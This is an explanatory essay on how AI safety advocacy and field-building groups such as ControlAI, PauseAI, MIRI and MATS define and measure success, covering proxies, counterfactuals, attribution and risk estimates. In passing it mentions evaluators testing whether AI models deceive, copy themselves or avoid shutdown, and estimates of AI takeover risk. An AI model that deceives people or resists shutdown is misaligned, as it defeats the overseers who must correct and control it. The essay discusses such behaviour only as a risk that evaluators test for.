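# How AI safety advocacy and field-building organisations define and measure success

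## What do these organisations do, and what would it mean to measure their success?

AI safety advocacy and field-building organisations both say they aim to lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Advocates try to change what governments, companies or the public decide, through briefings, campaigns and protest. Field-builders try to increase the number, skill and coordination of the people who work on the problem.

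Both rest on a contested belief, held by some researchers and executives, that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They think the danger is greatest if companies build superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, before anyone knows how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes the warning to "many experts" and also lists geopolitical instability and misuse as dangers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. Both statements appear in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Others doubt the danger or think the alarm is overdone. Senator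 Bernie Sanders had to answer accusations of alarmism when he presented a US bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A day earlier President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

### The organisations

In 2025 the training organisation BlueDot Impact interviewed about 30 people in the field, mostly about Britain. It defines advocacy as any activity aimed at influencing decisions within political, economic and social institutions, which includes public lectures and policy papers as well as marches.

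ControlAI, a non-profit operating in Britain and the United States, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its staff brief lawmakers, help journalists and video-makers cover the subject, and help members of the public write to their representatives. They have briefed more than 400 lawmakers since November 2024, according to the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*. ControlAI also drafts legislation, including the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

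PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development (building the most capable new systems) until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It relies on volunteers, national chapters and street protest. PauseAI says its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In May 2024, it coordinated protests in thirteen countries.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Dan Hendrycks directs, does both advocacy and field-building. It organised the one-sentence statement of 2023 in which scientists and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and it also does technical research and trains researchers.

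Among the field-building programmes, MATS began as a side project of full-time Stanford students and now pairs newcomers with established researchers who mentor them on a research project. BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as an AI safety training provider and now also makes grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15 million up to 1 November 2026, with almost all of the money granted in 2026. AI Safety Camp forms small teams that work part-time, mostly online, on a research project for a few months.

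The foundation Coefficient Giving uses the term "capacity-building" for training other people instead of doing the research oneself. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker there, starts her argument for this work from what she describes as the naive case. A person can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. A persuader who succeeds almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal points out that the argument needs two premises, one about how good the persuader's own work would have been and one about how easily people of similar talent change course. She defends the second with evidence from surveys and life histories, but admits that she has only intuitions about the first and no rigorous method of comparison.

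### How large the field is

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety that year, up from 400 in 2022. Of these, 600 were in technical research and 500 in everything else, including policy, governance and advocacy. He listed every organisation he knew of, checked its team page, LinkedIn entries and publications, and then settled on what he called "an intuitive guess". Readers found that he had counted one organisation twice and left out people who give only part of their time to safety. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. The estimate is therefore reliable only to an order of magnitude. Advocates are a small part of it, with 79 staff at the nine organisations that McAleese labels as advocacy,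 including 20 at PauseAI and 10 at ControlAI.

Funding has grown faster than headcount. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, tracks thirteen funders, whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to roughly $1.85 billion. That total counts some money twice, because one funder gives through another, and several entries are guesses. Figures for past giving also differ. Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million rather than $351 million because it totals the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds.

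Little of this money reaches street-level campaigns. Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025, while PauseAI says everything it achieved in three years, across more than 15 countries, cost under $600,000. PauseAI takes the low figure as a sign that donors neglect its kind of work, but a sceptical donor could take it as a sign that donors don't think the work is worth funding.

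### The terms, with one invented example

Suppose a group briefs 100 lawmakers about superintelligence. Afterwards, 40 of them sign a statement supporting a ban. Ten of the 40 would have signed without a briefing, and no law follows.

The group presumably had a *theory of change*, an account of how its own activity would lead to its final goal. The chain of causes might be that lawmakers who hear about the risk take it seriously and say so in public, that enough public support produces a law, and that the law stops companies from building something uncontrollable. Real organisations publish such chains. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* considers why no pause exists yet, rules out a shortage of worried experts or public support, and partly blames race dynamics, the pressure on companies and countries to be first. The grassroots group Humans in Control states its theory in one sentence, which says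 that it sees political will as the main bottleneck and organises ordinary people to increase it. Publishing the chain lets outsiders ask which link is weakest. In the invented case, the chain held as far as the signatures, but the link from there to a law either broke or has not yet been tested.

Evaluators sort the results of such work into three levels. *Outputs* are what an organisation produces, here 100 briefings. *Outcomes* are the changes that follow, here new signatures on the statement. *Impact* is the effect on the final goal, here the probability of a catastrophe. The group controls its outputs almost entirely and its outcomes only in part, and it cannot observe its impact. The lack of a law does not show what impact the group had, because the forty names might make a law more likely three years later or might provoke an organised opposition.

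In a real British case close to the invented one, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A campaigner can count the signatures as a success, while a critic who accepts the same facts can point to the refusal.

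Because nobody can observe the impact, organisations use a *proxy measure*, something countable that stands in for a goal they cannot measure. In the example, the signatures are a proxy. Funders use proxies too, and some say so. Coefficient Giving writes that its aim "isn't to move money" and describes its dollar totals as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it finds and how quickly it approves them. This is a modest claim, since a funder could find many opportunities that seem promising and be wrong about all of them.

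The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. For signatures, it is 40 minus 10, or 30. For laws, it is zero. We know the 10 only because the example stipulates it. A real group cannot observe what the same lawmakers would have done without a briefing. It could compare them with similar lawmakers it never met, or pick at random whom to brief first and count signatures before briefing the rest. Without such a comparison, the 10 is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. If 35 lawmakers would have signed anyway, the effect would be 5 signatures instead of 30.

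*Attribution* means assigning a result, or a share of it, to one of its causes. This is a separate problem from estimating the counterfactual, and the two can give very different answers. If the 30 extra lawmakers signed only because they had both heard the briefing and received letters from constituents organised by another group, removing either group would remove all 30 signatures. Each group could correctly claim a counterfactual effect of 30, and a donor who added up their reports would count 60 extra signatures instead of 30. If either the briefing or the letters would have been enough, neither group made a counterfactual difference, although together they caused the result. Crediting each group with 15 signatures avoids double counting in both cases, but it is a bookkeeping convention. ControlAI runs both kinds of activity itself, and tells visitors to its site that lawmakers support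 its campaign "in part" because of the thousands of messages they have received, but does not say how large that part is.

Careers raise the same difficulty. Marius Hobbhahn attended MATS in early 2023 and went on to start Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. According to Bergal, someone had given Hobbhahn the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, he had taken a master's degree and begun a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and he already had a grant from another fund to do safety research on the side. MATS could reasonably list Apollo among its results, but some of the credit could also go to the book, the degrees and the grant.

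*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. If the invented group sets a goal of 60 signatures for the following year, the easiest way to reach it is to brief lawmakers who already agree. If 60 sign but 50 would have signed anyway, the count has risen by half while the counterfactual effect has fallen from 30 to 10, without anyone having lied.

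### Who uses the measures

Staff need numbers quickly, because measuring impact in ten years' time won't help them decide what to change now. An adviser in the invented group wants to know this month whether a shorter briefing wins more signatures than a long one. The raw rate of 40 in 100 is often enough for this, since the comparison is still informative if about the same proportion would have signed anyway in both months.

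A funder needs to know the counterfactual and the cost because it has to compare this group with others, some of which do entirely different work. If the briefings cost $120,000, each signature cost $3,000, but each *extra* signature cost $4,000, and the second figure is the one worth comparing. The funder's own money also has a counterfactual, because another donor might have paid instead. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for a pooled fund, lists budgets, track record and the "counterfactual likelihood of funding" as things that small donors would otherwise have to investigate themselves.

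Professional grantmakers can do that investigation, but there are few of them. A new grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post. Coefficient Giving recently approved a $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation. Decisions that fast leave little time for a study with a comparison group, so they probably favour organisations whose figures an outsider can check in an afternoon.

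The figures also help to attract funding, and readers often meet them in documents that ask for or recommend a donation, though this does not make them wrong. In a post describing its first year, PauseAI UK (2026) also told readers that it had no funding beyond the middle of 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) compares the number of signatures ControlAI collected with the size of its team, roughly three advisers, and concludes that more money for the work would probably be among the most cost-effective options available.

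Recruits are each deciding where to spend one career, so an organisation's average record matters less to them than what one more person would add. Bergal relies on this reasoning when she argues that many of the next hires at large technical and policy organisations would do more good by founding a training organisation or joining one early. One more organiser could give a struggling group its first success, even though another adviser might add nothing to a group with an excellent record.

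Critics want to know about costs that the organisation has no reason to record. Someone who doubts the extinction risk would consider the ban harmful and be relieved that no law followed. Others share the worry but object to the method. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who expects a popular movement to "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals and to tie reasonable organisations to protesters whom the public sees as cranks. BlueDot Impact heard a related complaint in its interviews, that British groups make incompatible demands, which gives the government the impression that civil society cannot agree on what it wants and makes it easier for ministers to do nothing. The 40 signatures in the example could add to this problem if another group were collecting names in the same building for a different bill.

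## Why is success at reducing AI risk hard to define?

A charity that hands out mosquito nets can compare malaria deaths in the villages it serves with deaths elsewhere. An AI safety group is trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, and it has no second world to compare with ours. Some people who share the group's concern also disagree with it about what outcome to aim for, or about what stands in the way of that outcome.

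### One event, which may never come

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 10 per cent and one group's work cuts it to 9.9 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that cut is worth about eight million lives in expectation at today's population. But if the catastrophe never comes, that outcome won't show whether the group helped, because a catastrophe was unlikely even without its work.

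If the group helped, the probability of survival was 90.1 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if it made no difference. The standard way to weigh evidence between two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here the evidence is survival, and the ratio is 0.901 divided by 0.900, or about 1.001. A ratio of exactly 1 would give no information. An observer who was 50 per cent confident that the group had helped should be 50.03 per cent confident after seeing that outcome.

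A catastrophe would be only slightly more informative. The ratio would be 0.099 divided by 0.100, or 0.99, and the observer's confidence would fall from 50 per cent to about 49.7. Survival would be weak evidence even of a much larger effect. If a group halved the risk, from 10 to 5 per cent, survival would raise the observer's confidence from 50 per cent to only 51.4.

Medical researchers detect small effects by comparing thousands of treated patients with thousands of others. Researchers can't do the same for an organisation that tries to reduce AI risk, because they can observe only one world. If the organisation lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 9.9 per cent, detecting the change by the usual standards of a clinical trial would require about 1.4 million worlds with the organisation and as many without it.

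There is also no date on which anyone could declare the danger over. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023) compares the forecasts of 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. Both groups estimated the probability of a broad set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in population or well-being. The medians were fairly close, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. But the worried group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the whole period. Someone who accepts the sceptics' forecast would therefore not treat a century without such a disaster as proof that efforts to reduce the risk had succeeded.

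### Ban it, or build it safely

The physicist Max Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divides the field into two camps. One thinks market competition, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, and wants its own company or country to get there first and do it safely. The other, which includes Tegmark, wants nobody to race towards it. Some people in the first camp would object to his description of them. His best evidence is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but when he invited the heads of the leading US AI companies to sign a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, none of them did.

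The 2023 statement named a danger but no remedy, so both camps could count each signature as a success. A call for a specific remedy, prohibition, divided them. One person who replied to Tegmark, apparently an OpenAI employee, wants thoughtful regulation of AI but would not sign it. This person argued that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a prohibition would probably lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety. On that view, the ban ControlAI is working for would be a failure.

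Smaller events divide people in the same way. If an AI company hires a respected safety researcher, someone who expects superintelligence to arrive anyway would probably call this a success, because one more careful person now works where it matters. A supporter of a ban might call it a distraction or even a loss. The company can point to the hire when critics call the company reckless, a problem that one reply to Tegmark describes as "cover for racing". The researcher may also become less free to speak. According to Tegmark, an employee of a leading company said he would sign the 2025 statement if he did not fear for his career.

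Suppose a government opens an institute to test new models before their release. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, five of whom listed thorough safety tests among the technical work that might prevent a catastrophe. Those five would presumably welcome the institute. A campaigner for a ban could object that it was set up on the assumption that companies will keep building models, and that ministers can now cite it as proof that they have acted. Neither side can reliably judge the institute on the day it opens, because its findings might change both opinions. If it found that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown, for example, campaigners would have better evidence for a ban than they could have produced themselves.

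*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, rejects the idea of opposing sides. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well if the race continues. Both could be worth doing. The reply claims that Plan 2 gets far more money, so even someone with more hope in Plan 2 should expect extra money to do more good in Plan 1. If so, people in both camps could count the safety hire as progress. But this holds only if Plan 2 does not speed up the race or make it more respectable, and many supporters of a ban think it does both. The reply also argues that a lot of AI policy work does nothing about extinction risk. If that is right, a group could get a law passed without advancing either plan.

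### What is holding things up

People who agree on the goal can still disagree about what limits progress towards it. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 specialists to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say how. Eight talked about technical solutions, seven about regulation, six about spreading a safety mindset among AI developers, four about a better basic understanding of AI and three about slowing development down. Some gave several answers. The sample was informal and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential research group, and the interviews ended in February 2024. The answers are therefore weak evidence of what the field thinks now, but they show that these specialists, who all took the risk seriously, did not agree on what success would look like.

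An organisation's view of the main obstacle to reducing AI risk largely determines what it measures. ControlAI believes the main obstacle is a lack of awareness. Its staff say that most of the lawmakers and journalists they reach have never heard the problem explained in plain terms, and that a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone's support. If they are right, the number of people briefed is a fairly good measure of success, because most people who hear the argument will accept it.

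If people hear the argument but aren't persuaded, the group should measure their beliefs before and after the conversation. Rosenberg and colleagues did this, with discouraging results. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. A lawmaker who has never thought about the subject may be much easier to persuade than a practised forecaster with a settled view, but the next visitor may also find it easier to change the lawmaker's mind back.

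In July 2026 the head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs officials in Europe and at international bodies, argued that the present bottleneck is political will, not research. He declared an interest, since his organisation does this kind of work. Part of his case rests on ratings of AI companies' safety practices by SaferAI, another organisation in the field. The best company scores 35 per cent, while a hypothetical company that adopted the best practices found at any of them would score 59. The best company could therefore gain 24 points from existing practices, and he concludes that governments will have to enforce what competition discourages. But researchers could reply that the hypothetical company would still fall 41 points short, and that some of those points may depend on methods nobody has invented.

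He describes political will as a funnel that perhaps 100 to 1,000 decision-makers have to pass through, and wants funders to judge the work by how many minds it changes. He reports that 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent of the total, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over it. He considers only about three, including sponsors of bills, to be much further along the funnel. A group would report the 40 if it thought awareness was scarce, but the three if it thought political will was.

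He also expects "almost nothing" from one 30-minute meeting with a minister's chief of staff. He cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, the best method of persuasion he knows of, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 of a standard deviation. He argues that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly and from independent people, so he would value a fourth meeting with someone who has already had three. That meeting would not increase a count of lawmakers briefed. Voters' attitudes and lawmakers' signatures are different outcomes, so the doorstep result does not refute ControlAI, but it is a reason to check whether lawmakers who sign have changed their minds.

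Those who think knowledge is scarce are often reluctant to name a measure of success. When the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked the researcher Richard Ngo how basic science would reduce the risk, he said he could make something up but mostly tries not to. He considers it "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps", in ways nobody can predict. A handful of the other specialists interviewed thought people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of impact. The history of science gives this view some support, but the view leaves funders with little to go on except other scientists' opinion of the work.

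Field-builders tend to see a shortage of people, or of people in the right places. One proposal likens them to a recruitment and operations team for the rest of the field and divides their success into three factors:

- *Contributors* are the individuals who make a positive contribution to AI safety. A field-builder could count the people in particular roles, and the share of suitable students who know that the roles exist.
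- *Contributions* are what those people put in, which a field-builder could measure by hours worked, assessments of performance, publications, or organisations started.
- *Coordination* is how well the contributions fit together. Surveys could ask researchers whether they know one another's research plans, and ask heads of organisations whether they are satisfied with how they collaborate.

One factor can improve without the others. A programme might double the number of contributors while half of them lack a mentor or enough computing power, or while three teams unknowingly run the same experiment. The proposal includes a warning that all three can improve without reducing the risk, because more people working together efficiently on a bad strategy will not help. Its overall test is whether the AI safety community is satisfied that everyone with the right strengths is working on the problem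 as efficiently as possible. But that community includes both of Tegmark's camps, and a programme that sent most of its graduates to AI companies would probably satisfy only one of them.

How much the hypothetical group that briefed 100 lawmakers, won 30 extra signatures and got no law achieved depends on the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is awareness, its result is the 100 lawmakers it briefed. If it is persuasion, the result is the 30 signatures, and if it is political will, perhaps nothing. If it is talent, the group's best result might be a junior adviser who learned the job there and then left to start another group.

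### Counting in probabilities

The obvious common unit of success is the probability of catastrophe. A group would succeed to the extent that it lowered this probability, by whatever means.

This definition has several advantages. It describes the goal itself rather than a proxy. It counts partial success and distinguishes good work from luck, since a group that cut the risk from 10 to 9.9 per cent would have succeeded even if the catastrophe happened. Work that makes things worse can receive a negative score. People also have to state their beliefs precisely enough for others to dispute them. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities partly because they let outsiders track who is consistently right about AI progress.

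There is no established figure for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, examine how a forecaster might justify an estimate. Insurers use past cases, but no set of past events closely resembles extinction caused by AI. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that AI has so far caused too few deaths for a useful trend line, and that such a trend would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit by combining data on thousands of small impacts with a model of impact energy. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and government.

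Estimates of AI risk have to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the expert forecasters put it close to zero.

A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster can be trusted on rare disasters, as Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so rates a one-in-a-million danger as ten thousand times likelier than it is. Under one common scoring rule, the first forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead, and under another rule about a trillion. The defence from Metaculus therefore works for predictions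 about AI progress, which events confirm or refute every few months, but does not apply to the chance of extinction.

Reporting an organisation's success is even harder, because it requires estimating both the actual risk and what the risk would have been without the organisation's work. Suppose both groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues agreed that an organisation had removed one hundredth of the risk. The worried group, starting from 20 per cent, would credit it with a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. The sceptics, starting from 0.12 per cent, would credit it with 0.0012 points, about 170 times less. The groups would therefore disagree about whether the organisation was worth funding, despite agreeing about what it had done.

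New evidence will probably not settle this soon. The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

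Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk. Advocacy is meant to produce that kind of change, but the participants linked it to the release of GPT-4, not to any campaign. Revisions can also be far larger than the effect a single group might claim. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the risk of an AI takeover would be about 45 per cent if the world carried on roughly as it is and about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. He later changed the second figure to about 19 per cent. Both versions make an agreement look very valuable, but the 12-point revision is 120 times the effect of the group that cut the risk from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

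A group can still use the definition privately to judge which of two projects is more likely to help, but it cannot honestly present that judgement in an annual report as an achieved result.

### After a ban

ControlAI at least has a goal that outsiders could see it reach: an international ban, which it gives itself about a 10 per cent chance of securing on a budget of $50 million a year. A reader of its plans asked what would happen next if $300 million over five years secured a worldwide ban, enforced through limits on computing hardware and on some research. The reader pointed out that non-profits that achieve their purpose often drift into a new one, and that the coalition behind the ban might include people who wanted to ban other technologies.

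ControlAI's staff replied that they would celebrate and give the team a long holiday. They said somebody would then have to maintain the ban, update it as technology advanced, and build institutions that could cope with the powerful AI still in use. They did not insist on doing this themselves, and said it would be "a completely fine outcome" for ControlAI to wind down. They agreed that a general movement against technology would be bad, though better than extinction, and gave this as one reason they campaign only about superintelligence.

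Even a signed treaty would count as success only while governments enforced it. It would also expose a disagreement that campaigners can ignore for now, between those who never want superintelligence and those who want it once it is safe. ControlAI's staff said they were unsure whether the later work would include finding a safe way to build superintelligence.

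## Does advocacy depend on exceptional people, or can an organisation make it routine?

ControlAI's staff believe that work on AI risk has depended too heavily on the talent of a few people. In a 2026 plan addressed to large donors, they called this the *artisanal* approach. A gifted writer produces a successful book, or someone with good connections persuades powerful people to sign a statement, and each decides what to do mostly by personal taste. ControlAI prefers *scalable processes*, meaning written, measured routines that ordinary new staff can carry out and more money can enlarge. Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

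1. Nobody can repeat a one-off success simply by spending more on it.
2. People who work in the artisanal way put little effort into defining success, and do not write the definition down.
3. They therefore judge their results by rationales improvised for the occasion, and a clever person can improvise one for almost any result.
4. Numerical intermediate goals avoid this. A manager can show a new graduate a number and say "make it go up", and both can see whether it has.
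5. Donors should therefore pay for scalable processes.

ControlAI models its advocacy on the sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people move from first contact to purchase and works on the steps where it loses them. It looks for the most ambitious goal that it can both act on and count. It began with lawmakers' signatures on a campaign statement, and later added a harder goal, public declarations by lawmakers it had already briefed. A speech or article counts only if it explicitly mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. If staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons, ControlAI treats that as a failure, however well the work goes. Its main evidence that beginners can do this comes from Canada, where one employee with no policy experience briefed dozens of lawmakers in about half a year.

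### A book and a one-sentence statement

ControlAI gives two examples of artisanal work, both successes that it admires. One is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in September 2025. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like present techniques will kill everyone. MIRI (2025) reports that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views, and that several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. Some journalists called it essential reading and others dismissed it.

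The objective of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The strategy names policymakers, their advisers and the public as the main audiences, and lists a short book for general readers among the planned projects. It contains no numerical targets. MIRI found it hard to measure which channels worked, so it decided to try many of them.

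A reader asked that year what would count as a good or a bad result by December. MIRI's communications manager replied that the only concrete metric that really mattered was "do we survive", then gave some nearer-term signs. It would be good if new staff could write for MIRI without getting important things wrong, if more people used its new website, and if others reported that its materials had helped them in policy conversations. It would be bad if the book project had stalled or if everything still depended on a few people. The manager would not announce what MIRI would finish and when, because people are more likely to complete big projects they have not announced. So ControlAI exaggerates when it claims that nobody writes these definitions down, but it is right that MIRI's contained few numbers. Most of the signs concerned MIRI's own capacity, and few measured whether anyone had changed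 their mind.

A book can have numerical targets. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares asked supporters to order early because advance orders count towards first-week sales, which decide a book's place on the bestseller list. That place affects how many people read the book, so the steps form a small funnel. Before publication, readers discussed an estimate that the book had about 5,000 advance orders and would need 20,000 more to reach number one. After it appeared at number seven on the combined print and e-book list and number eight in hardcover, one reader of *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* asked what a place on the list implied, and another answered that bookshops use it to decide what to stock. A place on the list doesn't measure how many readers the book persuaded. MIRI could have set a target for that too, such as the share of congressional offices in which someone had read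 the book, or the change in readers' opinions from before they started it to a month after they finished.

Without such a target, MIRI had to judge the book by impressions. Its staff thought that friends and strangers had become more aware of the danger, and that conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier. These signs are weak, because a member of Congress who disliked the book is unlikely to have told MIRI, and a year of AI news could have produced the same change without the book. Relying on them is close to what ControlAI complains about. But MIRI also wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, which suggests it had not talked itself into believing the book was a triumph, and it planned to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats work. A reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked which past projects had been "home runs"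 and how MIRI could tell.

MIRI does set targets for things that are easy to count, and it admits when it misses those targets. It aimed to raise $6 million by the end of 2025, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that it raised $3.4 million, about 56 per cent of the target.

MIRI's experience gives more support to ControlAI's claim that money cannot repeat such a success. In 2024 MIRI was already short of Yudkowsky's "time, energy, and endurance" and wanted another public face. It had trouble hiring because it needed people who write extremely well, argue validly and share its view of the danger, and few do all three. At the end of 2025 its chief executive, president and researchers still held most of its meetings with policymakers. The book's sales could not pay for another attempt either, since it had cost far more to produce and promote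 than it earned.

ControlAI's other example is the 2023 CAIS statement on extinction risk. CAIS published it to open up discussion and to show how many experts and public figures took the gravest risks seriously, but set no target for how many should sign. ControlAI points out that no organisation, including CAIS, has since persuaded the heads of all the top companies to sign anything as candid.

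The method is easy to repeat, however. Anyone can write a sentence and invite people to sign it, as ControlAI does with lawmakers. The 2025 call for a prohibition also used this method, but without persuading the company heads. The difficult part in 2023, which an organisation cannot easily make routine, was finding words that were alarming enough to matter and that people with opposed interests would still sign.

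### What the routine borrows

ControlAI asks British lawmakers to support a statement that begins with a paraphrase of the CAIS statement, in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority. ControlAI's staff acknowledge that the CAIS statement has helped them greatly, but most of the lawmakers they brief have never heard of it until staff bring it up. It became useful with those lawmakers once someone raised it in a meeting.

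Suppose the invented group that briefed 100 lawmakers and won 40 signatures mentioned the CAIS statement in every briefing, and would have won only 25 signatures without it. The statement would then have added 15 signatures. If the group grew and briefed 400 lawmakers at the same rates, the statement would add 60, with no further spending on the statement itself. A one-off success can therefore become more valuable as an organisation does more of the routine work that uses it. A donor cannot order a second such success, so many attempts are likely to fail, but they may still be a good use of money.

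One-off works also build on one another. The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Apple Books opens by mentioning the 2023 statement. In *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, the Center for AI Safety invites readers of the book to sign up for a summary and regular news by email. MIRI planned to write less in 2026 and spend more time helping other people use what it had already written.

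Such works lose value with age. ControlAI's staff say that the CAIS statement is "starting to get old". They also say that a single signature seems weak, almost fake, to politicians, who would expect someone who feared that everyone would die to talk about it constantly. The staff conclude that a statement needs a sustained campaign behind it. But the campaign will also need new statements from people whose names impress lawmakers.

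ControlAI also depends on well-known people more directly. Connor Leahy, who was prominent in the field as head of the AI company Conjecture, leads its American work from Washington. ControlAI says the Canadian hearings resulted from its work, and although the employee who helped bring them about may have been a beginner, the witnesses included Leahy, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the researcher David Krueger and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon. MIRI also reports Bourgon's testimony as its own news, so the same appearance counts as a result of both ControlAI's scalable process and MIRI's artisanal one.

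ControlAI would rely more on exceptional people if it had more money. With a budget of $500 million a year, it would hire policy advocates with very strong networks. It would also hire about 20 people for its advertising team, at salaries of $200,000 to $400,000, and it wants that team to be able to invent new methods as well as follow existing ones.

ControlAI's staff reply that all their work with lawmakers began with people who had no political connections and at most a few years' experience in policy, so connections cannot explain the early results. They add that later recruits start with advantages the first ones lacked, including a tested briefing and a list of lawmakers who have already signed. On this account, talented people would improve the process, but it works without them. This fits what happened in Britain, where the group started by writing to lawmakers who did not know it.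 It fits the United States less well, because one of the field's best-known figures now leads the work there.

The reply also leaves out whoever designs the process. Somebody at ControlAI had to decide that signatures were worth counting, and later that public declarations were worth more. The staff say they have changed goals before, when they found one closer to what they cared about. They could not have made that decision from the numbers in the funnel. Their largest claim, that $50 million a year would give them a 10 per cent chance of securing a ban, also rests on judgement. Two of the people who wrote the plan guessed separately and arrived at similar figures. One of them had first tried to multiply the chances of passing each obstacle, but came to distrust the calculation and went with instinct. A new graduate can check whether the number of signatures has risen, but has no comparable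 way to check that guess.

### The case for rare successes

Holden Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* (2016) gives donors reasons to keep looking for the next such book, which they would stop doing if they took ControlAI's advice literally. The essay explains why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, and he regards them as equally good.

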